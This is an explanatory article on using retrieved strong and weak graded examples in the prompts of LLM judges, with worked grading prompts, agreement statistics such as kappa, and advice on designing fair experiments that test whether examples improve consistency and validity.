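# Retrieved good and bad examples as guidance for LLM judges

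## What is an LLM judge, and what do good and bad examples add to its prompt?

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare texts, such as chatbot replies, student essays or legal arguments. Developers use LLM judges to test new models, pick the best of several candidate replies and label training data, and some teachers and researchers use them for grading. Their main attraction is cost. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that expert assessment is expensive and hard to scale, while older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, miss much of what makes an open-ended answer good.

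Most LLM judges score texts using a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score. Some judges' prompts also include examples of texts that already have a score. A developer can use the same examples every time, or a program can retrieve examples from a stored pool for each new text. Developers hope that a strong and a weak example will clarify what the rubric's words mean in practice.

Examples could make scores more consistent, so that they vary less across repeated runs, prompts and judges. Examples could also make scores more valid, so that they better reflect the quality they should measure. Scores can be consistent without being valid, as when a judge gives every essay a 7.

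### Scoring one text, comparing two

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where each C is a candidate text and R is the result. The judge scores a single text when n is 1, which is called pointwise judging, and compares two texts when n is 2.

A typical single-text prompt, from *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026), contains an instruction, a response and a score rubric. The judge writes feedback, then gives a whole-number score from 0 to 4. A pairwise prompt contains two responses to the same instruction, and the judge picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. The order of the responses can sway the verdict, so developers often run the comparison twice, once in each order, and count contradictory verdicts as a tie.

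Comparing texts works well for ranking them. But a teacher deciding whether one student passes may have no second text to compare, and a ranking of thirty essays does not show how many are good enough. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links single-text scoring to tasks such as rubric-based grading and educational feedback, where the score has to be meaningful on its own. Much of the argument for examples is that they give a judge scoring a single text something to compare it with.

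### What a rubric contains, and where it runs out

Some rubrics are checklists. *GIM* (2026), a test of models on tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, breaks the ideal response into clear, measurable and independent criteria that each test one thing, and includes negative criteria as well as positive ones. Other rubrics describe levels. *Training data generation for context-dependent rubric-based short answer grading* (2026) uses three non-overlapping levels: full credit, partial credit and no credit. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes every point on its five-point scales, but reports that five levels were too fine for some criteria, even for expert raters, and uses yes-or-no rubrics in some cases instead.

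If the middle level of a three-level rubric reads "partly explains the mechanism", it is unclear how much explanation is enough. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where a term has several meanings, from vagueness, where the meaning is clear but the boundary is fuzzy. "Partly" is vague, and adding detail to a rubric does not remove every borderline case. Partial credit in exam grading raises the same problem, since both strict and liberal readings of it are workable. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), the stricter prompt sometimes withheld credit from answers with partly correct ideas, so the study added a liberal policy that rewards partial progress.

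Graders with the same instructions can still give very different scores. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners and 26 LLM judges scored the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. Everyone had the same question, official answer and grading regulation. The regulation sorts reasoning into grades such as "acceptable" and "good" but doesn't define the difference between them. One candidate reached the correct conclusion but never cited the section of the law that decides the case. The examiners gave this answer 1, 7 and 8 out of 10. One treated the missing citation as fatal and the other two treated it as a flaw, and the regulation allows both readings.

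The 26 LLM judges were given no examples. On the disputed answers, 22 of them scored in or near the range of the two generous examiners, and none reproduced the strict examiner's scores. The judges' agreement with one another is weak evidence of which reading is right.

A rubric can also define every criterion precisely without determining which reply is better. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a student asking how to get to campus. One reply offers walking and the bus and mentions the cost, while the other briefly recommends a single option. The rubric rewards naming two options, mentioning cost, choosing one option and using at most twelve words, so each reply meets two criteria and fails two. If the first two criteria weigh 0.35 each and the others 0.15 each, the fuller reply wins 0.70 to 0.30, but if the weights are swapped, it loses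 by the same margin.

Better reasoning helps a judge follow an explicit rule for such conflicts, but it cannot help the judge work out a weighting that nobody wrote down. When Pan and colleagues left the weighting unstated, GPT-6.1-sol's output omitted the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

LLM judges can also use the same scoring scale differently. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays from 0 to 1,000 with the same rubric. Some systematically scored lower or higher than others, and this difference in severity reached 219 points, although the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores. Averaging repeated runs made a judge's scores steadier but no more accurate.

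In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the number scale. When GPT-5-mini judged replies to hard chat prompts, its average score, converted to a 100-point scale, fell from 97.4 on a 0–5 scale to 93.3 on a 0–10 scale and 89.9 on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. Scale anchoring is fixing what a score means, for example by showing the judge a text that earned a 3.

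An alternative to adding examples is to rewrite the unclear clauses. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an editor model rewrite the clauses on which five judges disagreed most. This raised agreement among the judges more than editing arbitrary clauses did, but it brought them no closer to human annotators. On two of the three datasets, agreement among the judges also missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

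### Inflated and tied scores

Judges that rate single responses without a reference answer tend to give high scores and to give many responses the same score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve judge models rate the preferred and rejected replies to 5,000 prompts, scoring each reply on its own ten times. The most consistent judges returned their own most frequent score in only 70–80% of runs, and the least consistent in 40–50%. Some judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave the rejected replies average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

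The study also counted how often a judge scored the preferred reply strictly higher, and how often it scored it at least as high. The difference between the two counts is the share of ties, and whatever remains is the share of pairs in the wrong order. For two of the judges this gives:

| Judge and scale | Right order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B, 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
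| Llama3 70B, 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale breaks many ties. For Llama, most of the newly separated pairs come out in the order GPT-4 preferred, which counts as the right order here. For InternLM, only about half do, so the extra points on its scale added little besides noise.

Newer models also produce ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different values, and two replies to the same prompt tied about 67% of the time. On 7,000 matched pairs, asking the model to compare the replies directly cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. When the single scores tied but the reference labels favored one reply, direct comparison nearly always produced a winner and was right 78.5% of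 the time. So the model could often tell apart replies that it had scored the same. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate sets of four replies from 1 to 10. Its tie rate was lower, but still 20.4%.

How closely scores crowd together depends on the judge and the task. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which concerns research-level mathematics, Qwen judges clustered their scores near 10, while GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale. In *Before the Action* (2026), Zhong, Jiang and colleagues asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence. The models' rubric scores fell within bands less than one point wide on a five-point scale, but pairwise comparison separated the models clearly.

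LLM judges seem to do much better on simple ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten recent models with human raters on the sentiment and toxicity of single sentences. The judges' average scores were off by only 0.11 points on a 1–7 scale, though errors on individual sentences were larger. Longer prompts with more examples and more detailed instructions cut the average error on toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 but made almost no difference on sentiment. Because the instructions changed too, the gain can't be attributed to the examples alone.

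Girrbach and colleagues suggest that judges rate generously because most replies look strong in isolation. If so, adding other texts with known scores to the prompt should help, because the judge can compare the reply with them. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

### How examples get into the prompt

A language model's output depends on its prompt and its weights, the numbers set during training. Fine-tuning changes the weights, while in-context learning puts examples in the prompt, which affect only that call. A developer can therefore replace a faulty example in seconds, but has to send the examples with every call and pay for the extra text.

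With the parts of the prompt written out, the judge becomes

s = J(x, I, R, E)

where x is the item to score, I the instructions, R the rubric, E the examples and s the score. Each example consists of a text, its score and sometimes a rationale, a written explanation of why the text earned that score. Because a language model usually draws its output from a range of possibilities, J really gives a probability for each score, and a single run returns one draw. Examples improve consistency if they concentrate those probabilities on fewer scores. They improve validity if they shift them towards the right score. Either can happen without the other.

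E is empty when the prompt contains only the rubric, and it is the same for every item when the examples are fixed. With retrieval, E depends on x, so the judge may be given different examples for two students' answers. This makes the examples more relevant, but the difference in examples can also cause a difference in scores.

The procedure begins with a pool of texts that have already been scored. The scores usually come from people, and when several people have scored the same text, their scores have to be combined. *MADRAG* (2026), a system for scoring essays, averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number. Lail and Markham used a judge model to score their example. This takes less work than collecting human scores, but it anchors later scores to the model's own scoring tendencies.

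Next, a separate model turns each text in the pool into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred, produced so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *MADRAG* stores each essay's embedding in a database with the essay, its overall score and its score on each trait in the rubric.

When a new item arrives, the program computes its embedding too and looks for the closest ones in the pool. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers treated as arrows:

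cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The formula multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by both arrows' lengths. A value of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. For example, if a new answer has the embedding (0.6, 0.8) and two stored answers have (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0), all three arrows have length 1. The similarities are therefore 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and 0.6 + 0 = 0.6, so the program retrieves the first stored answer before the second.

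Examples can also be retrieved without embeddings. *KIWI* (2024), which presents a dataset of instructions for revising long answers, used BM25, a formula that scores texts by the words they share and gives rare words more weight. It compared the users' instructions rather than the revised answers, so it retrieved examples where users had asked for similar things.

Similarity also doesn't indicate quality. A good and a poor answer to the same question may share most of their words and so count as similar, and the three texts most similar to the one being judged may all have the same score. *MADRAG* aims for examples that span the rubric's scoring range, which is one of several possible ways to choose them.

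Finally, the program inserts the retrieved texts into the prompt with their scores, and perhaps their rationales, and the judge scores the new item.

### One answer, two prompts

Take an invented question from a school science test, worth two points. The first prompt has only the rubric:

```
Score the student's answer from 0 to 2, using the rubric.
Write one sentence of explanation, then the score.

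Question: Why does sweating cool the body?

Rubric
2: The answer explains the mechanism.
1: The answer partly explains the mechanism.
0: The answer does not explain the mechanism.

Answer to score:
"Sweat evaporates from your skin, and that makes you cooler."
```

A teacher could defend any of the three scores. The answer might get a 2 because it includes the mechanism, evaporation. It might get a 1 because it leaves out that evaporating water takes heat from the skin. A very strict reader could give it a 0 because "makes you cooler" only repeats the question. An LLM judge may return different scores on different runs, or consistently return one that the teacher who wrote the rubric would reject.

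The second prompt is the same except for a contrasting pair, which the program inserts between the rubric and the answer:

```
Teachers have already scored these two answers.

Answer: "Sweat evaporates, and the water takes heat
away from the skin."
Score: 2
Reason: Names evaporation and explains where the heat goes.

Answer: "The sweat dries off your skin, so you cool down."
Score: 1
Reason: Describes evaporation but leaves out the heat.
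```

The prompt now shows that evaporation without heat earns one point, which the rubric left open. The new answer also leaves out heat, so it should get a 1. The two examples are very similar but earned different grades, so they form a boundary pair that shows where full credit begins.

The rationales matter because two texts always differ in several ways, and their scores alone don't show which difference counted. Here, the stronger example uses the technical word "evaporates" where the weaker one uses "dries". Without the rationales, a judge could attribute the higher grade to that word and give the new answer a 2 because it also contains "evaporates".

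The pair also covers only one boundary between scores. If the next student writes "Sweat is cold, so it cools your skin", the judge has to choose between 0 and 1, and neither example shows how to tell those two scores apart.

### Examples and reference answers

A reference answer is a correct answer to the same question, which the judge uses for comparison. For the sweating question, it might be "As sweat evaporates, it takes heat from the skin." It shows what a full answer contains, but not how many points a student loses for leaving out the heat. An example is another text with its score, and may answer the same question or a different one.

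Reference answers matter a good deal to LLM judges, although all three examiners in the Thai bar examination had the official answer and still gave scores of 1, 7 and 8. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues withheld the official answer from a panel of three judges, the judges' agreement with each other fell from 0.77 to 0.47, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Withholding the grading regulation lowered it less, to 0.57.

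The two kinds of help overlap when an example with full marks answers the same question as the new item, as the stronger answer about sweating does. The example then also serves as a reference answer, so any improvement in the scores could come from seeing a correct answer rather than from seeing how a grader applied the scale. An experimenter can separate the two effects by taking the examples from other questions or by giving the rubric-only judge the reference answer too.

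## How can one tell whether examples made a judge's scores better?

Adding a strong and a weak example to a judge's prompt will usually change some of its scores. To find out whether the new scores are better, a developer has to measure consistency and validity separately. There are several kinds of consistency, and examples could improve one without changing the others.

### Four kinds of consistency

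The simplest kind is consistency across repeated runs, where the judge, the prompt and the text all stay the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two replies 50 times on each of 29 tasks. The flip rate is the share of runs that depart from the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict) / (all runs)

A judge that picks the same reply in 43 of 50 runs has a flip rate of 14%, close to the study's average of 13.6%. Few tasks were near that average, though. On 14 of them the flip rate averaged 2.9%, and on the other 15 it averaged 23.6%. Yagubyan chose replies of similar quality and shuffled their order between runs, so these figures probably include some effect of order and are higher than they would be for easier comparisons. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero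 cut the average to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

When a judge compares two answers, its choice should not depend on their order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the choice in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120b and in up to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also report position bias, which is how far a judge's share of wins for the first answer departs from one half. The two measures can differ because opposite errors cancel out in position bias. A judge that wrongly favors the first answer in ten pairs and the second in ten others has no overall position bias, even though 20 of its verdicts depend on the order.

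For consistency across prompt wordings, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same 880 items under two instructions that ask for the same thing. One version asks whether a statement is "factually correct" and the other whether it is "accurate". Because a judge may change its verdict even when the wording stays the same, they subtract one rate of agreement from another:

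cost of rewording = agreement across exact repeats − agreement across wordings

Llama 3 8B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It gave the same rating every time when the prompt stayed the same, but only 66.8% of the time when the wording changed, a drop of 33.2 points. The average drop on this task was 18.1 points, compared with 3.4 to 5.7 points on the three tasks where judges chose between two options.

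The subtraction can make a noisy judge look robust. DeepSeek V4 Flash's agreement on coherence fell by only 5.4 points, but it had less agreement to lose because its baseline rate of repeating its own rating was only 67%. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from a judge that repeats fewer than 90% of its verdicts on a task.

Adding examples changes a prompt much more than rewording a sentence does. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test of stability. So a developer who has shown that the rubric-only prompt is stable can't assume that the version with examples is too.

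The last kind is consistency across judges, which matters to anyone who may later replace the judge model. In Yagubyan's study, the two judges' majority verdicts matched on 22 of the 29 tasks. Judges can also rank texts similarly but score them differently, as the essay judges in Sunkavalli's study did.

### Validity, and the judge that always answers 7

Validity, or how well scores track the quality they should measure, needs its own test. A judge that gives every text a 7 repeats its scores on every run and with every prompt wording, and it agrees completely with a second judge that does the same, but its scores contain no information about which texts are good. It can even look accurate, because it will match experts most of the time if they give most of the texts a 7.

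*JudgeSense*, a published test, had a similar problem. In its first version, the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose the first answer looked perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version, and the new one shows each pair in both orders, so such a judge is right only half the time. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) first check for constant scores. They point out that such checks can only weed out bad judges. To show that a judge is valid, experts have to grade the same texts without seeing the judge's scores.

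Researchers then compare the judge's scores with the experts', and the right measure depends on what the scores are for. Correlation shows whether the judge ranks texts in the same order as the experts, which is enough for picking the best of several replies. But a judge that marks every student two points too low still has a perfect correlation. The average error shows this gap, which matters if the scores decide who passes.

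### Correcting for lucky agreement

When the scores are categories such as pass and fail, the obvious measure is the share of verdicts on which judge and human agree. But two graders who both pass most students will often agree by luck. Kappa, also called Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that would arise if each grader kept the same pass rate but handed out passes at random. Suppose a judge and a human each grade 100 answers:

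| | Human passes | Human fails |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 60 | 10 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 20 |

The judge and the human agree on 80 of the 100 answers, and each passes 70. By chance, both would pass an answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both would fail it with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A judge that passed every answer would agree with this human on 70 of them, but its kappa would be 0.

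Kappa depends on how often each grader passes answers as well as on how often the graders agree. If two graders each passed 50 of 100 answers and agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.60. If each passed 90 and they agreed on 80, it would be about −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Kappas from different datasets are therefore hard to compare, so a test of whether examples help should compare prompts on the same items.

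It also helps to report wrong passes and wrong fails separately. The judge in the table makes ten of each. Another judge could reach the same 80% agreement with 20 wrong passes and no wrong fails. Examples of weak work might reduce this leniency without changing the overall agreement much.

Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot replies. For every judge, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 34 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if chance agreement were one third, as they estimate. Most of the rest probably comes from ties, since their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie.

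Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike, so on a ten-point scale a judge that is one point off does as badly as one that is nine points off. Quadratic weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Oᵢⱼ is the share of texts that the judge scores i and the human scores j, Eᵢⱼ is the share expected by chance, and k is the number of possible scores. The measure compares the average squared difference between the judge's and the human's scores with the average expected by chance.

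For example, suppose a human gives 30 answers a 0, 40 answers a 1 and 30 answers a 2. Two judges use each score as often as the human does, and each disagrees with the human on 20 answers. When they disagree, the first judge is always off by one point and the second by two. Both have an ordinary kappa of about 0.70, but the first has a weighted kappa of 0.83 and the second only 0.33. The judge that always answers 7 also has a weighted kappa of 0, because its errors are exactly as large as chance predicts.

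### Judges that are consistent and wrong

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency and validity on the same texts. GPT-2, a very small language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored each answer from 0 to 100, and two judges scored each one three times with the same rubric.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
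| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average overscoring, in points | 23.0 | 9.5 |

The more repeatable judge was less accurate. The two judges' scores also correlated better with each other, at 0.531, than with people's scores. Both judges are small and old, and the nine people agreed almost perfectly, which is rare for open-ended answers. The gap could be smaller in other settings, but the study shows that a judge can be almost perfectly repeatable and still have poor accuracy.

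A judge can look consistent because it repeats the same error. Norman and colleagues measured repeatability and position bias for 16 judges. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest position bias. It chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would do so half the time. Rerunning the same prompt can't reveal this bias, because the judge favors the same position on every run.

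A judge can also give the same verdict when it should change it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the rubric's criteria for 1,000 health conversations but kept the replies the same. A judge that followed the rubric would have reversed its verdict every time. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases with one set of replies and 32.2% with another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures.

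Agreement among judges can be misleading in the same way. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five judges rated each answer on three rubrics, and the researchers averaged the correlations between pairs of raters:

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
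|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

On the first two rubrics, the judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but they agreed with people much less. The gap was smaller for task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can verify. Averaging the judges' scores raised their agreement with people, but not to the level people reached with one another. On linguistic acceptability, the correlation with two people's average rating rose from about 0.25 for one judge to 0.38 for all five, compared with 0.43 for a third person's ratings.

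*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a larger gap when three LLM judges and three people rated how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement was 0.41 among the judges and only 0.09 among the people. Each judge's scores correlated weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). This is weaker evidence against the judges because the average of three people who hardly agree is a poor standard.

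Evidence also suggests that more consistent judges are more accurate. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions. They counted how often a model's judgment of two answers changed when the answers swapped places, and how many verdicts would have to change to produce a coherent ranking, in which A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Models that did better on these measures also tended to do better on two benchmarks of judging accuracy, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.89.

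So consistency is a useful clue when choosing between models, but its correlation with accuracy doesn't show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate. More capable models are probably better at both. In Sunkavalli's study, averaging repeated runs made the scores more consistent but no closer to human ones. Han and Kim's edited rubrics raised agreement among judges but not between judges and people.

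Noise limits how accurate a judge can be. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with a perfect standard can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, the share of its variation that isn't noise. Yagubyan put the reliability of GPT-4o-mini's single scores at about 0.58, which caps the correlation at about 0.76. Examples that reduce noise raise this cap, but they may not make the judge more accurate.

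### When the experts disagree

Researchers often merge several people's scores into one label, usually the mean or the median, and treat it as the right answer. In the Thai bar examination, one answer got a 1, a 7 and an 8. The median is 7, so a judge that gives a 7 appears to be right, and the label doesn't show that one examiner gave the answer a 1.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the individual ratings behind three tests of LLM judges on software tasks. One test used 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to explain changes to their code. Six people rated each message from 0 to 4, and their ratings were at least two points apart on nearly half of the messages.

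Merged labels can make a judge look better than a person. When Mistral Large rated the readability of code, its agreement with the median of nine people's ratings was 0.28, while the people's agreement with one another was 0.23. But the median of nine ratings is a much less noisy target than one person's rating. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other eight, agreement was 0.40. This was higher than the judge's 0.28, although the sample was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

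Comparing a judge with people only on disputed items also gives the judge a false advantage. On code summaries that three people had all rated differently, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with their median rating was between 0.41 and 0.45, while the people's agreement with one another was close to zero. The people's agreement was low partly because the researchers selected these summaries for that disagreement, without using the judge's scores.

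To check this, He and colleagues held out one of the three human raters to act as the judge and selected the summaries on which the other two disagreed. That rater had an apparent lead of 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python code, compared with 0.26 and 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo on the same summaries. GPT-4-turbo's apparent superiority is therefore no evidence that it judges better than people do.

A test of examples should keep every expert's scores and use a held-out expert as the benchmark. If the same teacher scored both the example pool and the test items, the judge may learn that teacher's habits, such as taking off a point for poor spelling. This improves the scores for a teacher who wants the judge to apply her own standard, but other experts might not find them any better.

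### A fair test

The simplest experiment compares a rubric-only prompt with one that also contains retrieved contrasting examples. If the scores improve, the cause could be the contrast, the similarity of the examples or just the presence of some graded texts. The second prompt is also longer and costs more. Six versions of the prompt, given to the same judge for the same items, can separate these explanations:

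| Version | What it adds to the rubric | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | Nothing | The starting point |
| Random examples | Two scored texts picked at random | Whether any graded texts help |
| Nearest examples | The two most similar scored texts | Whether similarity helps |
| Contrasting pair | A similar strong text and a similar weak one | Whether contrast helps |
| Contrasting pair, shuffled scores | The same two texts, with unreliable scores | Whether the judge uses the scores |
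| Rubric alone, repeated | Nothing, but averages several runs | Whether the same money does as much without examples |

The versions with examples should all contain the same number of texts, of similar length. The contrasting pair should also come from the new item's close neighbors. Otherwise it differs from the nearest examples in similarity to the item as well as in contrast, and one can't tell which difference mattered. Sometimes the two nearest texts will already have different scores. If this is true of half the items, the nearest-example and contrasting-pair versions may be identical for that half, and the measured effect of contrast would then be about half its real size.

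The experimenter can shuffle the scores by swapping the strong and weak scores in a random half of the pairs, so that on average they carry no information about which text is better. Swapping them in every pair would instead test whether the judge can follow a reversed standard. The examples shouldn't include rationales in this comparison, because a rationale would reveal the correct score. If the judge does equally well with shuffled scores, the examples must be helping in some other way, perhaps by showing what typical answers look like. This is a serious possibility, because most verdicts in the reversed-rubric experiment stayed the same when the criteria changed.

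The repeated version shows whether examples are worth their price. Suppose the rubric and the new answer take 500 tokens, the word pieces that companies charge for, and two examples add 1,000. For the same input cost, the developer could run the rubric-only prompt three times and average the scores. If the judge also writes feedback, each extra run adds output costs, so the fair number of runs is lower. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) used this kind of control to test whether varying the order of the score options improves a judge's scores. Every method got ten judgments per item, and one method repeated a fixed prompt ten times.

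If some examples answer the same question as the new item, all six versions should include a reference answer.

The experimenter then needs to measure each version's consistency and validity. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero with caching turned off, because a cache returns a stored reply when the same prompt comes in again, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent. The experimenter can also reword the instructions and reverse the order of the two examples.

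Repeated runs don't show how much a score depends on which texts happen to be in the pool, because the program retrieves the same examples each time. To measure this, one can split the pool at random into two halves, score every item with examples from each half, and compare the scores.

Testing several judges makes the result more general, but models from one company tend to share training data and behave similarly. In *JudgeSense*, the 25 judges came from only eight developers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for this, the effect of rewording clearly exceeded their minimum meaningful size on two of the four tasks. It would have done so on all four if they had treated the judges as independent.

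### Keeping test items out of the pool

Retrieval finds the stored examples most similar to the item being judged. If the stored examples include a copy of a test item, retrieval will show the judge that item with its correct score. The judge can then do well by copying that score, and the results will overstate how much the examples help with new work.

A few copies are enough to distort the result. Suppose the rubric-only judge is right on 70% of items, and 5% of the test items have a copy in the pool. If the judge copies the score each time, it gains 30 points on those items, which adds 1.5 points to its overall accuracy. Copying could therefore account for most of a two-point improvement. The error also favors prompts with the nearest examples over prompts with random ones, because the nearest examples will nearly always include the copy and random examples almost never will.

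The safest approach is to divide the data before building the pool. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained some of their judges, they similarly let no question appear in both the training and test data. Splitting individual answers at random is weaker, because one student may submit two drafts, or several students may copy the same paragraph from a website. All versions of a text should go on the same side of the split. The experimenter can then search for texts in the pool that share long passages with test texts or have very similar embeddings, and remove them from the pool.

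Excluding every answer to the same question can be too strict. A teacher who sets the same question each year will have graded answers to it and can sensibly use them as examples. In that case, the split should be by student, and the results for familiar and new questions should be reported separately. Choosing the cutoff for near-duplicates also takes judgment. Short answers to a science question naturally resemble one another, and removing all the similar ones would remove the close examples that retrieval is supposed to provide. Reporting results at two or three cutoffs would show how much they depend on the cutoff.

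The experimenter also has to choose settings, such as the number of examples and the embedding model. Picking the settings that work best on the test items is another form of leakage, so the experimenter needs a third set of items for choosing them.

### How many items the test needs

Because every version of the judge scores the same items, the experimenter can compare two versions item by item. McNemar's test does this for verdicts that are either right or wrong. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains, only the items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong give evidence about which version is better.

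Let d be the share of items on which exactly one of the versions is right, and g the gain in accuracy. For pass-or-fail verdicts, d is simply the share of verdicts that change. The number of items needed is then about

n = [1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − g²)]² / g²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a gain of size g if it exists. The formula is common in medicine, and *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* used it to plan a comparison of two ways of screening cancer patients.

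Suppose examples change 10% of the verdicts and raise accuracy by two points. Then d is 0.10, g is 0.02, and the test needs about 1,960 items. About 196 verdicts would change, 118 from wrong to right and 78 from right to wrong. If the examples change 20% of the verdicts and raise accuracy by ten points, the test needs only about 155 items. About 31 verdicts would change, 23 for the better and 8 for the worse, a much more lopsided split.

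A small gain is harder to detect when many verdicts change. If examples change 20% of verdicts but add only two points, the test needs about 3,920 items. Retrieval could easily have this effect, because the judge gets different examples for each item, and some may turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

Many experiments are too small to detect gains of this size. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways of reducing bias in LLM judges, used 400 items and estimated that it could reliably detect only improvements of about four to five points or more. If such a test finds no improvement, a two-point gain is still quite possible. Testing each version on different items would make small gains even harder to detect. Across 40 pairs of language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a paired test, which compares both models on the same items, typically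 needed less than half as many items as the unpaired formula required.

The choice of test also makes a small difference. In simulations, *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the standard and mid-p versions of McNemar's test detected real differences more often than the exact conditional version or the one with a continuity correction.

The figure of 1,960 items is for a single comparison. If the experimenter compares five pairs of versions and wants a 5% overall risk of a false alarm, a simple correction allows each comparison a 1% risk. Detecting the two-point gain then takes about 2,900 items. Choosing one main comparison in advance avoids most of this increase. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Thirty answers to the same question are not, because an example that misleads the judge about one of them may mislead it about the rest.

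McNemar's test relies on counts of right and wrong verdicts, so it doesn't apply to weighted kappa. Instead, the experimenter can draw a random sample of items from the test set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the difference in kappa. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference varies. For their agreement scores, He and colleagues used 2,000 samples.

Detecting a change in consistency requires a separate sample-size calculation. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) considers a judge that changes 5% of its verdicts when rerun with the same prompt. Detecting that an altered prompt raises this rate to 10% takes about 185 items, and detecting a rise to 8% takes about 477.

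## Which examples should be retrieved?

A set of 200 graded answers contains about 65 million possible groups of four examples. Nobody can test them all, so developers rely on selection rules.

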